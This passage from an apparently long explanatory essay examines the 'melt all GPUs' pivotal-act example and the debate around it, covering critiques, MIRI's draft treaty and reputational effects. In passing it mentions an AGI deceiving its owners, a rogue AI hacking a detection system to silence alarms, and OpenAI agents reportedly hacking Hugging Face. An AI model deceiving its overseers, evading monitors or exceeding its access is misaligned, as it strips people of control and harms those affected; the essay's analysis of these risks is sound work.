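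A three-month lead could still become decisive if AI suddenly began to improve much faster. Kosoy describes how this might happen with a simple model of growth. Let *x* be an AI's capability, and suppose that it grows at a rate of *kx*<sup>2</sup>, where *k* measures how efficiently the AI's developers turn capability into further progress. Then

*x* = 1 / (*k*(*T* − *t*))

where *t* is the time and *T* is the date at which the formula goes to infinity. Real capability would level off before then. Kosoy suggests that AIs designed to improve themselves could follow a much steeper curve than AIs that merely help human researchers, and that progress would speed up sharply when the steeper curve overtook the old one.

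Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader has five years left until *T* on the old curve and a rival is three months behind, with an AI about 5% less capable. The leader now switches to a method with a *k* ten times as large, so it has six months left instead of five years. The rival makes the same switch when it reaches the same level, three months later, but by then the leader's AI is twice as capable as the rival's. Two months after that, the leader's AI is four times as capable as the rival's, even though the lead is still three months.

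Nobody knows whether AI will follow a curve like this. Christiano had expected a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. According to a participant in the 2026 discussion, he now gives that only a 40% chance. If takeoff is slow, the short leads of 2026 favour defences that many companies and governments run together, because no single team will be strong enough to act alone. If it is fast, one team may briefly have the power that Yudkowsky's argument requires, but it will have even less time to make sure its AI is aligned.

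## Objections to anyone planning such an act

A team with a long enough lead and an aligned AI would still have to deal with governments. In 2021, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would be backing the team. If none was, the reader predicted, the nearest authorities would arrest the team as soon as the GPUs melted, confiscate its AGI and force the team to use it for other goals.

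Yudkowsky had no solution to this further "sociological problem", which he said would remain even after somebody solved alignment, though he thought it looked a lot less impossible than alignment itself. He did not expect the owners of any big AI laboratory, or their local governments, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act, though he thought they would accept making an AI more and more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody seemed to be doing it on purpose. In the least implausible scenario he could offer, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would form an isolated team inside the company or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore.

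The reader doubted that a state as small as Singapore could protect the team. Several major governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and the people who ran it, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for helping destroy other people's valuable property. The reader thought a partly aligned AGI in the hands of a weak state would be precarious. Someone replied in the thread that Singapore would be a much less attractive target for threats if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects.

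That reply gives up the main advantage of a limited task. In the original example, the machines melt only GPUs, but an AI that deters armies has to be able and willing to melt missiles and warships too. Its builders would have to align it well enough to judge threats and choose military targets. A LessWrong commenter thought the team would need an AI that could defeat every army in the world and then keep society from collapsing, and that building one safely would not be much easier than building a fully aligned AI. Deterrence might require less, since one demonstration could be enough. But it would not protect the team before the machines are ready, when police could search its building or an air force could bomb it.

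The reader also worried that nobody was working on this problem, so the plan could fail even if an unexpected breakthrough solved alignment. The reader had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had such a large political component, and suggested that he mention it more often, such as in the Arbital article.

### The harm done by the intention

Andrew Critch thinks planning such an act does damage long before anyone has an AGI to carry it out. In 2022 he asked readers to imagine an institution that plans to reduce the risk of human extinction by using AGI to forcibly shut down every other AGI project. He counts a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Such methods include hacking into rivals' computers, running AI-written media campaigns against them, and releasing tiny robots that find and destroy AI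 hardware without directly harming anyone. The last of these is more or less the GPU example.

An institution planning a pivotal act would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring organisations, which would then stop wanting to work with them. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and might suspect that any new colleague who sounded like an outsider was about to abandon the plan. If the team eventually got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence, and they would be hard to restrain when a rash decision could do the most harm.

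Critch expects rival laboratories to become more desperate and more willing to take risks if one company intends to overpower the rest, because they would stand to lose their say over the future and the chance to try their own ideas about safety. They would also fear being physically hurt if an attack on their hardware went wrong. He doesn't think a company could keep such a plan secret, since employees change jobs and take what they know with them.

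Critch offers these as predictions and cites no laboratory where they came true. He says with relief that the successful laboratories of the time, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold this philosophy. But there is some evidence for the effect on rivals. Emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in 2017 two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that part of OpenAI's goal was to avoid one, and they worried that Musk could create one too. Hassabis had announced no plan to overpower anyone, so suspicion was enough to motivate a competitor. This supports Critch's claim that fear of a takeover drives racing, but it also suggests that laboratories would keep fearing each other even if they all gave up pivotal acts.

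### The argument Critch rejects

Critch had heard dozens of people argue for a forcible shutdown, and at least a dozen of them were clearly not joking. Like Yudkowsky, they assumed that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AGI that kills everyone. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to build weapons that destroy the other groups' hardware.

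Critch agrees that AGI is that dangerous. He would accept the claim about other projects if "the group allows" were changed to "the world allows", and this difference is why he rejects the conclusion. If only the group could stop the other projects, it would have to do so by force. But Critch expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. The company can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

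Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy AI hardware for emergencies, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is building one recklessly. He suggests devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, because they would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he opposes AGI developers planning to build and use such weapons themselves. Having an AGI carry out the attack, or even design it, would add the risk that the AGI is deceiving its owners.

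Yudkowsky thought it was obviously impossible for humanity to develop this capability jointly. He told Critch to go and do it, and said he would then change how he spoke about pivotal acts. Alternatively, he suggested, Critch could start by getting gain-of-function research banned, which should be vastly simpler.

### Wentworth's comparison with virus research

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had made the same comparison to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly in order to study them. Critics fear that an accident could start a pandemic. Wentworth pointed out that the world had not banned this research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He thought AI would be much harder to regulate, because its most important problems are hard to notice, whereas everybody knows what a plague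 looks like, and because it has a giant economic incentive behind it that virus research lacks.

The comparison is fair, but the record is a little less bleak than he suggests. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, lifted that pause in 2017, and ordered a new halt to the most dangerous ones in May 2025. So governments do sometimes react to this kind of risk. However, these decisions covered only one country's research funding, which is far less than a worldwide ban, and the first pause lasted only three years.

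Another commenter thought governments might take AI more seriously than viruses, because a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone replied that COVID-19 had badly strained the United States and China and that a deadlier disease would be much worse. Others had heard suggestions that people should campaign against gain-of-function research partly as practice for banning dangerous AI. A failed campaign there would do less harm than a failed campaign on AI, which might turn the industry, or one of the political parties, against any regulation.

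Wentworth did not deny that planning a unilateral act would cause trouble, but he argued that Critch had listed the problems without comparing this approach with the alternative, getting all the major governments to jointly carry out something equally effective. He thought aiming for a unilateral act makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other people would react. Critch replied that Wentworth was still analysing the act without considering the effects of the intentions that lead up to it.

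Wentworth is right that Critch never makes the comparison, but his own estimate is extreme. Multiple orders of magnitude means that a unilateral act is at least 100 times as likely to succeed as joint action. No probability can exceed 100%, so anyone who gives joint action more than a 1% chance of success has to reject the claim. Wentworth gave no figure for either approach. His estimate also leaves out the harm a failed attempt would do. If a company's plan leaks and fails, the governments that might have cooperated on AI will have less reason to trust anyone who warns them about it.

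One commenter compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth thought a closer comparison was a harmless virus that makes people immune to all other viruses. He said that one should obviously release it, because approval through the normal medical system would take at least a decade and many people would die of viral diseases in that time. He suspected that most opponents of pivotal acts were reacting to the fact that villains in stories behave this way. He sometimes advises people to think of themselves as villains because, in his view, fictional heroes do stupid things to stay noble, such as refusing to sacrifice one bystander to save ten.

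Wentworth stipulates that his virus works as described. Approval procedures exist because people who invent treatments are often wrong about them and badly placed to judge them. A team with a new AGI would be just as badly placed to judge its belief that its machines would destroy only GPUs, and nobody outside the team would have checked it.

### A norm for teams that could act

Scott Alexander, a writer widely read by people who worry about AI, took a middle position. He agreed that founding a company in order to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that a good person who found they had an AI capable of destroying all competing projects should change their beliefs a great deal. The discovery would mean that other teams were probably close behind, that AI was advancing very fast, and that regulation had failed, since it had not stopped them. He therefore proposed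 a norm that good people who end up in this position should use the opportunity.

He did not expect the norm to speed up a race. He argued that bad people who want power will seize it whatever the norm is, so the norm affects only people who care about humanity's future. Those people should be equally happy for any other good team to act, so they need not race each other. He was more worried that a team would act before it was sure its AI was aligned. He thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis could handle that, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get it systematically wrong.

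One objection is what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If several teams can each act alone, the most optimistic team decides whether the act happens. Suppose five teams have AIs that are not safe enough, and each team has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its AI is safe enough. The chance that at least one of them acts is 41%. Competition would make this worse, because a team that thinks its rivals are about to act has a reason to lower its standards.

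Alexander's norm may also cause some of the fear that Critch describes. A rival cannot easily distinguish a company that plans to attack it from one that would attack only if it happened to become able to. Almost every laboratory considers itself good, and many distrust the others, so it is hard to rely on the promise that good teams will not race each other.

One commenter who defended pivotal acts thought that Alexander had not gone far enough. The commenter was more confident that the first AGI would be powerful enough for a pivotal act, though not that anyone could align it, and wanted laboratories to plan for one years in advance. The commenter argued that refusing to discuss the possibility would mean giving up on every future in which humanity turns out to need a pivotal act, and drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, which forced governments to adopt the extreme strategy of mutual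 assured destruction. A team that has spent years thinking about the act is less likely to rush into it. But the team would also hold the intention for years, and Critch says that the intention itself causes the harm.

### Pivotal outcomes and processes

About two months after his first post, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He keeps the goal of moving humanity onto a safer path but drops the requirement that a single person, institution or AI system do it. He calls the result a pivotal outcome. If many states and companies each contribute a part to bringing it about, he calls their work a pivotal process.

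Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if different groups designed the emitters, built them and installed them in different countries. Critch does not claim that this system would be enough to make the world safe, but he asks readers to assume it would so that he can concentrate on how it comes about.

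Critch quotes with approval the passage in *AGI Ruin* that rules out weak pivotal acts. Yudkowsky concludes from it that the builders need a strong AI and have to align it, while Critch considers it the main reason why nobody should try to get the whole result from one actor. Critch does not claim that humanity will manage the alternative, a process involving many actors, but he thinks it is safer because it changes the world a piece at a time. He also thinks it is easier, because it will not constantly alarm outsiders or require a laboratory to recruit people who think like Wentworth's villains.

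Yudkowsky replied sarcastically, asking Critch to describe the global dictatorship that would run the emitters and monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would kill opposing politicians with drones to keep civilian casualties down. He said he talks about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". A vague proposal always sounds less scary than a specific one, he said, so nobody could tell whether Critch's plan was gentler until Critch was more specific.

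Other readers raised practical objections to the immune system. One asked what would happen if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia and those countries had not joined, since setting off a weapon there could look like an attack. The same reader wondered how often it would fire at the wrong computers. Another thought that any system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would also be complex enough for the AI to hack, and that the AI could then stop the alarm from going off. These are good objections, and most apply equally to nanomachines that guard a ban on GPUs. They do not show that one laboratory would run either system better than a group of states.

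The defender of pivotal acts welcomed the idea of a process but did not want people to shun those who talk about acts. This commenter distinguished between a project that does not itself cause harm and a world in which less harm happens. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration prevented laboratories from using their own tests. This reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt somebody, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, extra approvals could slow down the most careful AGI project until a careless one overtook it. Another participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2% to 5%. At those odds, most of the effort should go into processes, but it would still be reckless to forbid people to study pivotal acts.

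### A political problem treated as a technical one

A later LessWrong critic thought the whole approach was a mistake because "do not build AGI" is a political demand that restricts people's freedom. Either a majority agrees on such a restriction and imposes it on the minority, or a minority uses overwhelming power to impose it on everyone else. The critic called "pivotal act" a euphemism for the second option. Even if the machines kill no one and do good overall, they are still a weapon, and people do not like having weapons pointed at them for their own good. If the world did agree to release the machines, that would amount to regulation enforced by the machines, and any country that had not signed up could treat the release as an act of war.

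Someone replied that government controls that could stop people from training an AI across many home computers also seem quite authoritarian. The critic agreed that all the options were bad. This concession weakens the objection, since a treaty may need nearly as much surveillance as the machines would. But a treaty would leave governments in charge, and people can vote out a government or challenge its inspectors in court. They have no similar power over a company whose machines are already everywhere.

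A commenter on Critch's first post described the choice as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would not need anyone's cooperation, and a ruler the whole world obeyed would not need any AI. Every realistic plan needs some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. The GPU example relies almost entirely on technical ability, but MIRI has since shifted to relying mostly on political ability.

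### MIRI's proposed treaty

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The 2021 example requires an AI that somebody has already aligned, so this removed its basis. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that does not require an aligned AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The halt would last until developers could build such an AI safely, which might take decades.

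The draft limits unmonitored hardware to 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone with a larger cluster, which would have cost roughly $500,000 or more in 2025, must keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That version notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. It gives countries 120 days to find and register all their larger clusters.

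The draft also limits the number of operations used to train a model. A company must report any training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and no run may exceed 10<sup>24</sup>. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit. The two kinds of limit work together because a small hidden cluster is too slow to be of much use. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s need 18 days to reach the reporting threshold and about five years to reach the upper limit.

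Better algorithms would weaken both this protection and the one-GPU rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, the limit would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to stay as strict. They therefore want to restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, though they say they are not excited about doing so. Yudkowsky's nanomachines would have left researchers alone, but the earlier draft of the treaty would let officials interview AI researchers and track where they work and live.

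The treaty and the GPU example compare as follows:

| | "Melt all GPUs" (2021) | MIRI's draft treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop others from building a lethal AGI | Stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe |
| Who acts | The first team with an aligned AGI | The United States and China, then other states |
| Consent | None | Governments that sign give it; those that refuse do not |
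| Hardware allowed | One networked GPU, in the lasting version | 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, more with it |
| Enforcement | Nanomachines melt the chips | Inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort |

The treaty has nearly the same goal as the pivotal act, but its signatories would carry it out instead of an AGI company. Critch had argued for almost exactly this division of labour when he said that humanity should be able to destroy dangerous hardware but that AGI companies should not be the ones to plan it. David Abecassis, a co-author of the treaty, presents it in military terms, comparing the signatories to former enemies who formed a defensive coalition against an urgent common threat.

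The plan still includes destroying chips. Under Article XII of the earlier draft, states may take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware", even against a country that never signed, if they have credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. The later version, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), allows force only in emergencies or after other methods have failed. States that use it must keep collateral harm low, explain their reasons in public and stop once the dangerous work stops. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews whether the attack was necessary. These rules are much better than relying on a private company's judgement, but they would do little to reassure a third country whose data centre the two superpowers had agreed to bomb. If that country had nuclear weapons, the attack could start a war.

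The draft leaves most chips intact so that people can keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues admit the risk that a country could break the agreement, seize its own monitored chips and start training before others could intervene. If the signatories had dismantled the chips and the factories, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Melting the GPUs would give the world more warning, provided something kept people from replacing them. Scher and colleagues accept less warning for a better chance that governments will sign.

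That chance is still small, and the team says the political will does not yet exist. Wentworth's doubts about joint action therefore apply to MIRI's own plan. Partial agreement would gain little time. The team estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. MIRI proposes to reach the full treaty in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Later stages would add regular contact between officials, advance notice of large training runs and eventually limits that each side can verify.

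Events in 2026 give some support to both Critch and Wentworth. The US already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to the OECD's *Singapore Seizes Luxury Home in AI Chip Smuggling Probe* (2026), Singapore has charged several people and firms over an alleged scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China by concealing who would use them, and police seized a $42 million house. The case shows that chips can slip past controls, but also that a small state will enforce another country's rules when it has reason to. In *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Hashim describes a proposed US Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to verify their location. He also reports the introduction of the Frontier Act, which would make AI developers publish transparency reports. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan cited the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging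 Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a preview of catastrophic risk. This is close to Critch's prediction that a surprising demonstration would push outsiders towards regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill also contains an emergency power to order shutdowns. But both measures were still bills when these articles appeared, and a reporting rule in one country is much less than a ceiling on training that American and Chinese inspectors enforce together.

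## How the example was read and what it did to reputations

MIRI now asks governments for a treaty, but longtime followers of its work still disagree about whether it once planned to melt the GPUs itself. Other readers have taken the example as advice to AI companies, as a single night of destruction, or as a euphemism for taking over the world. Each of these readings conflicts with something Yudkowsky wrote, but he also gave readers some reason for it.

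### A plan of MIRI's own

The fullest argument about MIRI's intentions took place on LessWrong in 2025. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) returned to a debate with Yudkowsky from more than 12 years earlier. Dai originally wrote that the debate was about MIRI's plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". ("Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's early term for an AI that is good for humanity.) Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that he had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade and did not recognise this as their plan. Dai then removed the words about taking over the world and noted the change in a footnote, remarking that what everyone on LessWrong knew 12 years ago now needed hard-to-find evidence.

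There is some evidence for the older plan. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the stated mission of creating a Friendly AI. In a video online by 2011, Yudkowsky explained why: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Dai thinks Yudkowsky gave up this plan in 2014 or 2015 in favour of a more limited AI that would carry out one task. The GPU example comes from this later period, but a reader who remembered the video could easily assume MIRI still meant to do the work itself.

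Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled in the same discussion that people at MIRI had talked in person about possible pivotal acts, "such as melting all GPUs". When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger. Taylor left MIRI in 2017, so if she remembers correctly, people there were using the example years before Yudkowsky gave it to Ngo. She did not claim that MIRI planned to do any of this, and said it was unclear how much power MIRI thought it had as an organisation.

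Yudkowsky's published statements contradict the literal reading, since he called the act unrealistic and said a better one existed. Dai partly supports him. One of Dai's comments mentions "the later 'burn all the GPUs' Task AI plan", which sounds like a real plan, but adds that this was not the AI's actual task. Dai declined to name the actual task because he had forgotten why Yudkowsky wanted it kept secret, but he thought it had similar problems. In another LessWrong thread, a participant thought MIRI had implied that the real act would be even further outside the Overton window than melting the GPUs. Neither remark is encouraging, though readers cannot check them.

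MIRI's recent statements describe a different aim. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) again said that stopping the race would require international coordination. These statements don't establish what its researchers hoped to do in 2015.

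### Advice to the first laboratory

Critch read the example as possible advice to AI companies. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he says he is not sure whether Yudkowsky wants AGI developers to plan on burning other people's GPUs, but that *AGI Ruin* "could certainly be read that way". He quotes point 7, where Yudkowsky writes that burning the GPUs would keep Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later. Critch does not quote point 6, where Yudkowsky says he doesn't advocate burning them. Yudkowsky mentions the example again in point 11, also without repeating the disclaimer. Someone who reads only point 7 or point 11 would see an action presented as effective, with no sign that Yudkowsky rejects it.

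This reading is also partly right, because Yudkowsky's denial covers only melting the GPUs. Telling a company director "not the GPUs, but something about as big" would still be advice.

Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers give that advice openly. Habryka said that if a race left a leading laboratory no choice but to build AGI, he would like it to try the acts on Arbital's list, such as uploading researchers or preventing hostile superintelligences. He thought this was enormously different from trying to take over the world oneself, and he wanted whoever did it to have as much legitimacy as possible. Another participant said that if a team had really solved alignment, checked its solution several times and settled how to govern the result by a "sane and moral process", they would want the plan carried out, "including 'burn all the GPUs' or similar". This participant leaves out Yudkowsky's reason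 for rejecting the GPU plan, which is that an easier act exists.

Dai doubted that a small team working fast and in secret could meet those conditions. Cryptographers have published security proofs for widely used systems, open to scrutiny by the whole research community, and some of those systems still turned out to be insecure years later because the proof relied on a false assumption. A secret AGI team would be working on a much less understood problem with far fewer people checking. The other participant answered that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure, and that some people being overconfident doesn't show that nobody can know when a system is safe. That is true in cryptography, but experts there learned a lot from systems that failed, and an AGI team might not survive a failure.

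In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, a reader described the GPU-melters as a small organisation "going rogue". A defender of pivotal acts replied that the real rogues are those who build AGI with no reasonable plan for a pivotal outcome, and called this "omnicidal". The reply made the advice sound almost like an order. A laboratory that accepted this view could hardly treat the GPU example as only a measure of difficulty.

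### One wave of destruction

Yudkowsky calls burning the GPUs an overestimate of what somebody would have to do. This puzzled one reader, who thought burning them would be far too weak. The reader expected people to treat the act as terrorism, imprison the team, rebuild the chips and carry on. Worse, the reader thought, it might create an extreme taboo on anything to do with AI safety.

The defender pointed to Yudkowsky's longer version, which includes preventing new clusters and dealing with governments' reactions. If Iceland melted the world's GPUs, for example, it would have to keep other countries from bombing its AGI project and be able to destroy replacement chips until humanity had decided what to do next. The reader admitted missing this condition but thought it was natural to picture a single act.

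The defender then suggested that a team could protect itself by using nanotechnology to move itself and its AGI to the Moon, with at least ten years of supplies, and melting the GPUs on Earth from there. The defender thought this was probably more than the team needed, but also far simpler than building an AI that understood all of human values. The defender even found it plausible that the whole world would give in for ten years or so after such a display of force. By the end, the reader thought that "melt the GPUs" was a very bad description of the act, which was "much more crazy" than it had sounded.

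Yudkowsky's wording largely caused this misreading. In the September 2021 chat, he describes using the machines "(only) to melt all GPUs", which suggests that they do nothing else afterwards. Point 7 of *AGI Ruin* has the same problem. Melting all GPUs once would not reliably stop a well-funded company for six months, because factories could re-equip it sooner. Its claim is therefore true only if the machines also block replacements, which Yudkowsky doesn't mention there.

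In November 2021 Yudkowsky had described a version in which the machines that melt the GPUs stay and enforce a limit, but he did so in a comment that most readers of *AGI Ruin* probably never saw. Other people kept having to explain it, as a commenter on Critch's first post, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, did in 2022. In 2025 Dai still objected that the AI race would restart "the day after with everyone building new GPUs". That is a good objection to melting the GPUs once, but it doesn't apply to the version with continued enforcement.

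### Another name for taking over the world

A commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, thought that "somehow taking over the world" was a core part of Yudkowsky's plan. The commenter found this terrible because it could lead to a stable totalitarian government, and preferred to bet on the many scenarios in which Yudkowsky is wrong about how hard alignment is and how suddenly AGI will arrive. Someone replied that this would not be domination in the usual sense, because human rulers need prisons and executions for lack of a better way to stop people, whereas a powerful AGI could make building a rival as hopeless as fighting gravity. Such an AGI would not need to be cruel, but it would also make resistance impossible, which is a large part of what people fear about totalitarian rule.

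Yudkowsky's text calls only for enforcing one rule about GPUs, not for replacing any government. But his machines would enforce the rule on every state, and he counts resisting governments' attempts to stop them as part of the job. In a later LessWrong thread, one participant described the likely result as a "feudal arrangement", in which the team would keep military supremacy, block AI projects and leave governments otherwise in place. Another agreed about most of what would happen but disagreed about how ordinary listeners would understand "taking over the world". This participant didn't want to use the phrase because they thought most listeners would expect it to mean replacing governments entirely.

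In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, Mayer (2023) expressed frustration that many people took "pivotal act" to mean some dystopian version of using AGI to take over the world. He defined a pivotal act as one that takes humanity out of danger and into a position from which it can flourish. Creating a global institution that regulates AI effectively would count, and so would eating ten bananas in 60 seconds if that somehow prevented a misaligned AGI from ever being deployed.

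But Mayer then concedes much of what he set out to deny. He says that nobody can reliably prevent a misaligned AGI without a lot of control over the world, and that in this sense somebody has to take it over "at least to a certain extent". He says every pivotal act he knows of, including uploading a human, eventually leads to some powerful controlling structure. He thinks critics make the same mistake when they propose regulation as if it required no such power. He is right that an effective worldwide ban needs strong enforcement. But who enforces it and whether anybody can remove them still matter a great deal, and a definition that covers both a treaty organisation and a secret team with nanomachines hides this difference.

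The dispute over the phrase may not matter much for reputations. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Ngo, to whom Yudkowsky had given the GPU example in 2021, was by then working at OpenAI. He argues that outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they judge the community by its effect on the balance of power and resist it. His examples of resistance include journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy and a movement in favour of open-source AI. He does not mention the GPUs, but his argument applies to them. Outsiders have little reason to care whether a team wants to rule the world or only to impose its will on one issue, because the team would look much the same while it was gaining the power to do either.

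Ngo also warns against seeing it as one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well, because this leads people to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. The argument for a pivotal act assumes almost exactly that job. Ngo instead recommends making contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates. Yudkowsky would probably object that the world may not cooperate, and that such contributions would then be no help.

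### Attempts to repair the term

People who tried to clarify "pivotal act" have not agreed on what it should mean. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon wanted readers to return to Arbital's definition. One commenter thought the phrase itself invited exaggeration because it sounds like something a journalist or a literature professor would say. The commenter suggested a duller term based on the definition, such as "gigayear benefit", but admitted that the shortened form, "gigyben", was terrible. Raemon liked "gigayear impact". Somebody else proposed acronyms, which Raemon thought would soon become hard to tell apart. Another commenter thought the effort was doomed because jargon always changes, and advised using more words when precision matters.

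The commenter who wanted to drop the term thought it appealed to people partly because of concrete stories like the GPU example. Reducing the risk from AI is a messy problem, he argued, and people are tempted to replace it with something crisp, such as "nanobots which will destroy GPUs". He called this a "wrong-way reduction", an idea from the writer David Chapman, in which the tidy problem is harder than the messy one it replaces. The GPU example fits this description fairly well if people treat it as a plan, since almost any political route looks easier than aligning a planet-wide swarm. Yudkowsky used the example to check whether a proposal is strong enough, and the description fits that use less well.

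The online explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?* gives a loose and a strict definition. In the loose sense, a pivotal act significantly delays AI progress or limits people's ability to build dangerous AI, and the explainer's example is using AI to "systematically destroy important computing hardware". A newcomer would see something very like the GPU plan presented as a typical pivotal act, without learning that Yudkowsky, the best-known person to describe that plan, had rejected it. The explainer then gives his stricter definition and adds that he meant an act involving powerful AI, so a human attack on one laboratory might count in the loose sense but not in his.

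Mayer's definition of a pivotal act doesn't require an AI. Habryka describes the international ban that MIRI now campaigns for as a pivotal act. Taylor remembers that when she discussed pivotal acts at MIRI, people thought only an aligned AGI could perform one. If the term now covers a treaty, someone can support "pivotal acts" while opposing everything that alarmed people about the GPU example.

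### The "supervillain" complaint

The clearest complaint about the example's effect on reputations came from a commenter on the EA Forum in 2022, responding to *AGI Ruin*. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's repeated suggestion of using AGI to "(metaphorically) burn all GPUs" made the AI safety community "seem thoroughly supervillain-y". The commenter also worried that somebody might actually try it with an AGI that was neither aligned nor powerful enough, and cause catastrophic damage. Even if nobody tried, the commenter argued, the suggestion would encourage a race, since a company that didn't get AGI first would expect somebody else to burn its GPUs.

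The commenter suggested that the major companies might instead agree to spend a good number of years building only AIs that were probably not power-seeking, while governments monitored computing power to stop anyone reckless. The commenter admitted to being more optimistic than Yudkowsky about several things, including a slow takeoff and AGI being at least 20 years away. The complaint was therefore partly about strategy, because somebody who thinks there is time for ordinary politics would see harm and no benefit in talk of burning GPUs.

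The defender who had compared pivotal acts to nuclear deterrence gave the fullest reply, arguing that refusing to consider extreme options amounts to deciding that sounding "weirdly extreme" is worse than human extinction. If there is a better way to stop dangerous AI from spreading, the defender said, people should find it by investigating and arguing, which they can't do if they treat most possible strategies as evil from the start. Yudkowsky had defended his blunt wording to Critch on similar grounds, and recommended George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which attacks the use of vague phrases to hide ugly facts.

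A commenter on Critch's post illustrated Yudkowsky's point, perhaps unintentionally. The commenter understood that the pulse emitters in Critch's "AI immune system" would still use explosive warheads, so the proposal amounted to firing missiles at suspected computers. The commenter noted how different it sounded when described that way, but also dismissed the emitters as just "one of those things people say" and put melting the GPUs in the same category, so the example's bluntness had not made this reader take it seriously.

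The defender's reply is a good argument for letting people discuss drastic acts, but a weaker one for bringing up this example so often. A group can study extreme strategies carefully without making its most quotable phrase an attack on other people's property and then assuring everyone that the real plan is something else. Some replies to the complaint probably made the problem worse. One person, normally a hardline libertarian, called the loss of everybody's GPUs an "easy tradeoff" and was willing to go "full Orwellian" on this subject.

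People who discussed the example could see the danger of being misquoted. In the exchange about Iceland and the Moon, the reader who doubted the plan twice reminded everyone that it was a thought experiment and that nobody was proposing it. That reader also worried that if somebody carried out the act, scientists would come to see all of alignment research as "megalomaniacal crackpottery", leaving the team to solve the rest of the problem almost alone. The defender answered that once humanity was safe, people could spend twenty or a hundred years arguing about whether the act had been proper. That reply addresses the worry about what happens after a success, but the complaint on the EA Forum was about damage that begins as soon as people discuss the plan, when nobody is safe yet and the field still needs allies.

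Nobody knows how much damage the example did. The complaint is one person's prediction, and the other evidence is individual reactions on forums whose readers already take AI risk seriously. Kosoy, who is sympathetic to many of Yudkowsky's worries, calls "melt all GPUs" an "(in)famous example", so it had a reputation of its own among alignment researchers. But nobody seems to have surveyed officials, AI developers or the public about it, or shown that any company changed its plans because of it. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay on power-seeking doubted that more careful behaviour could have done much, because any subject that becomes prominent in American politics tends to divide the parties.

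### The TIME article

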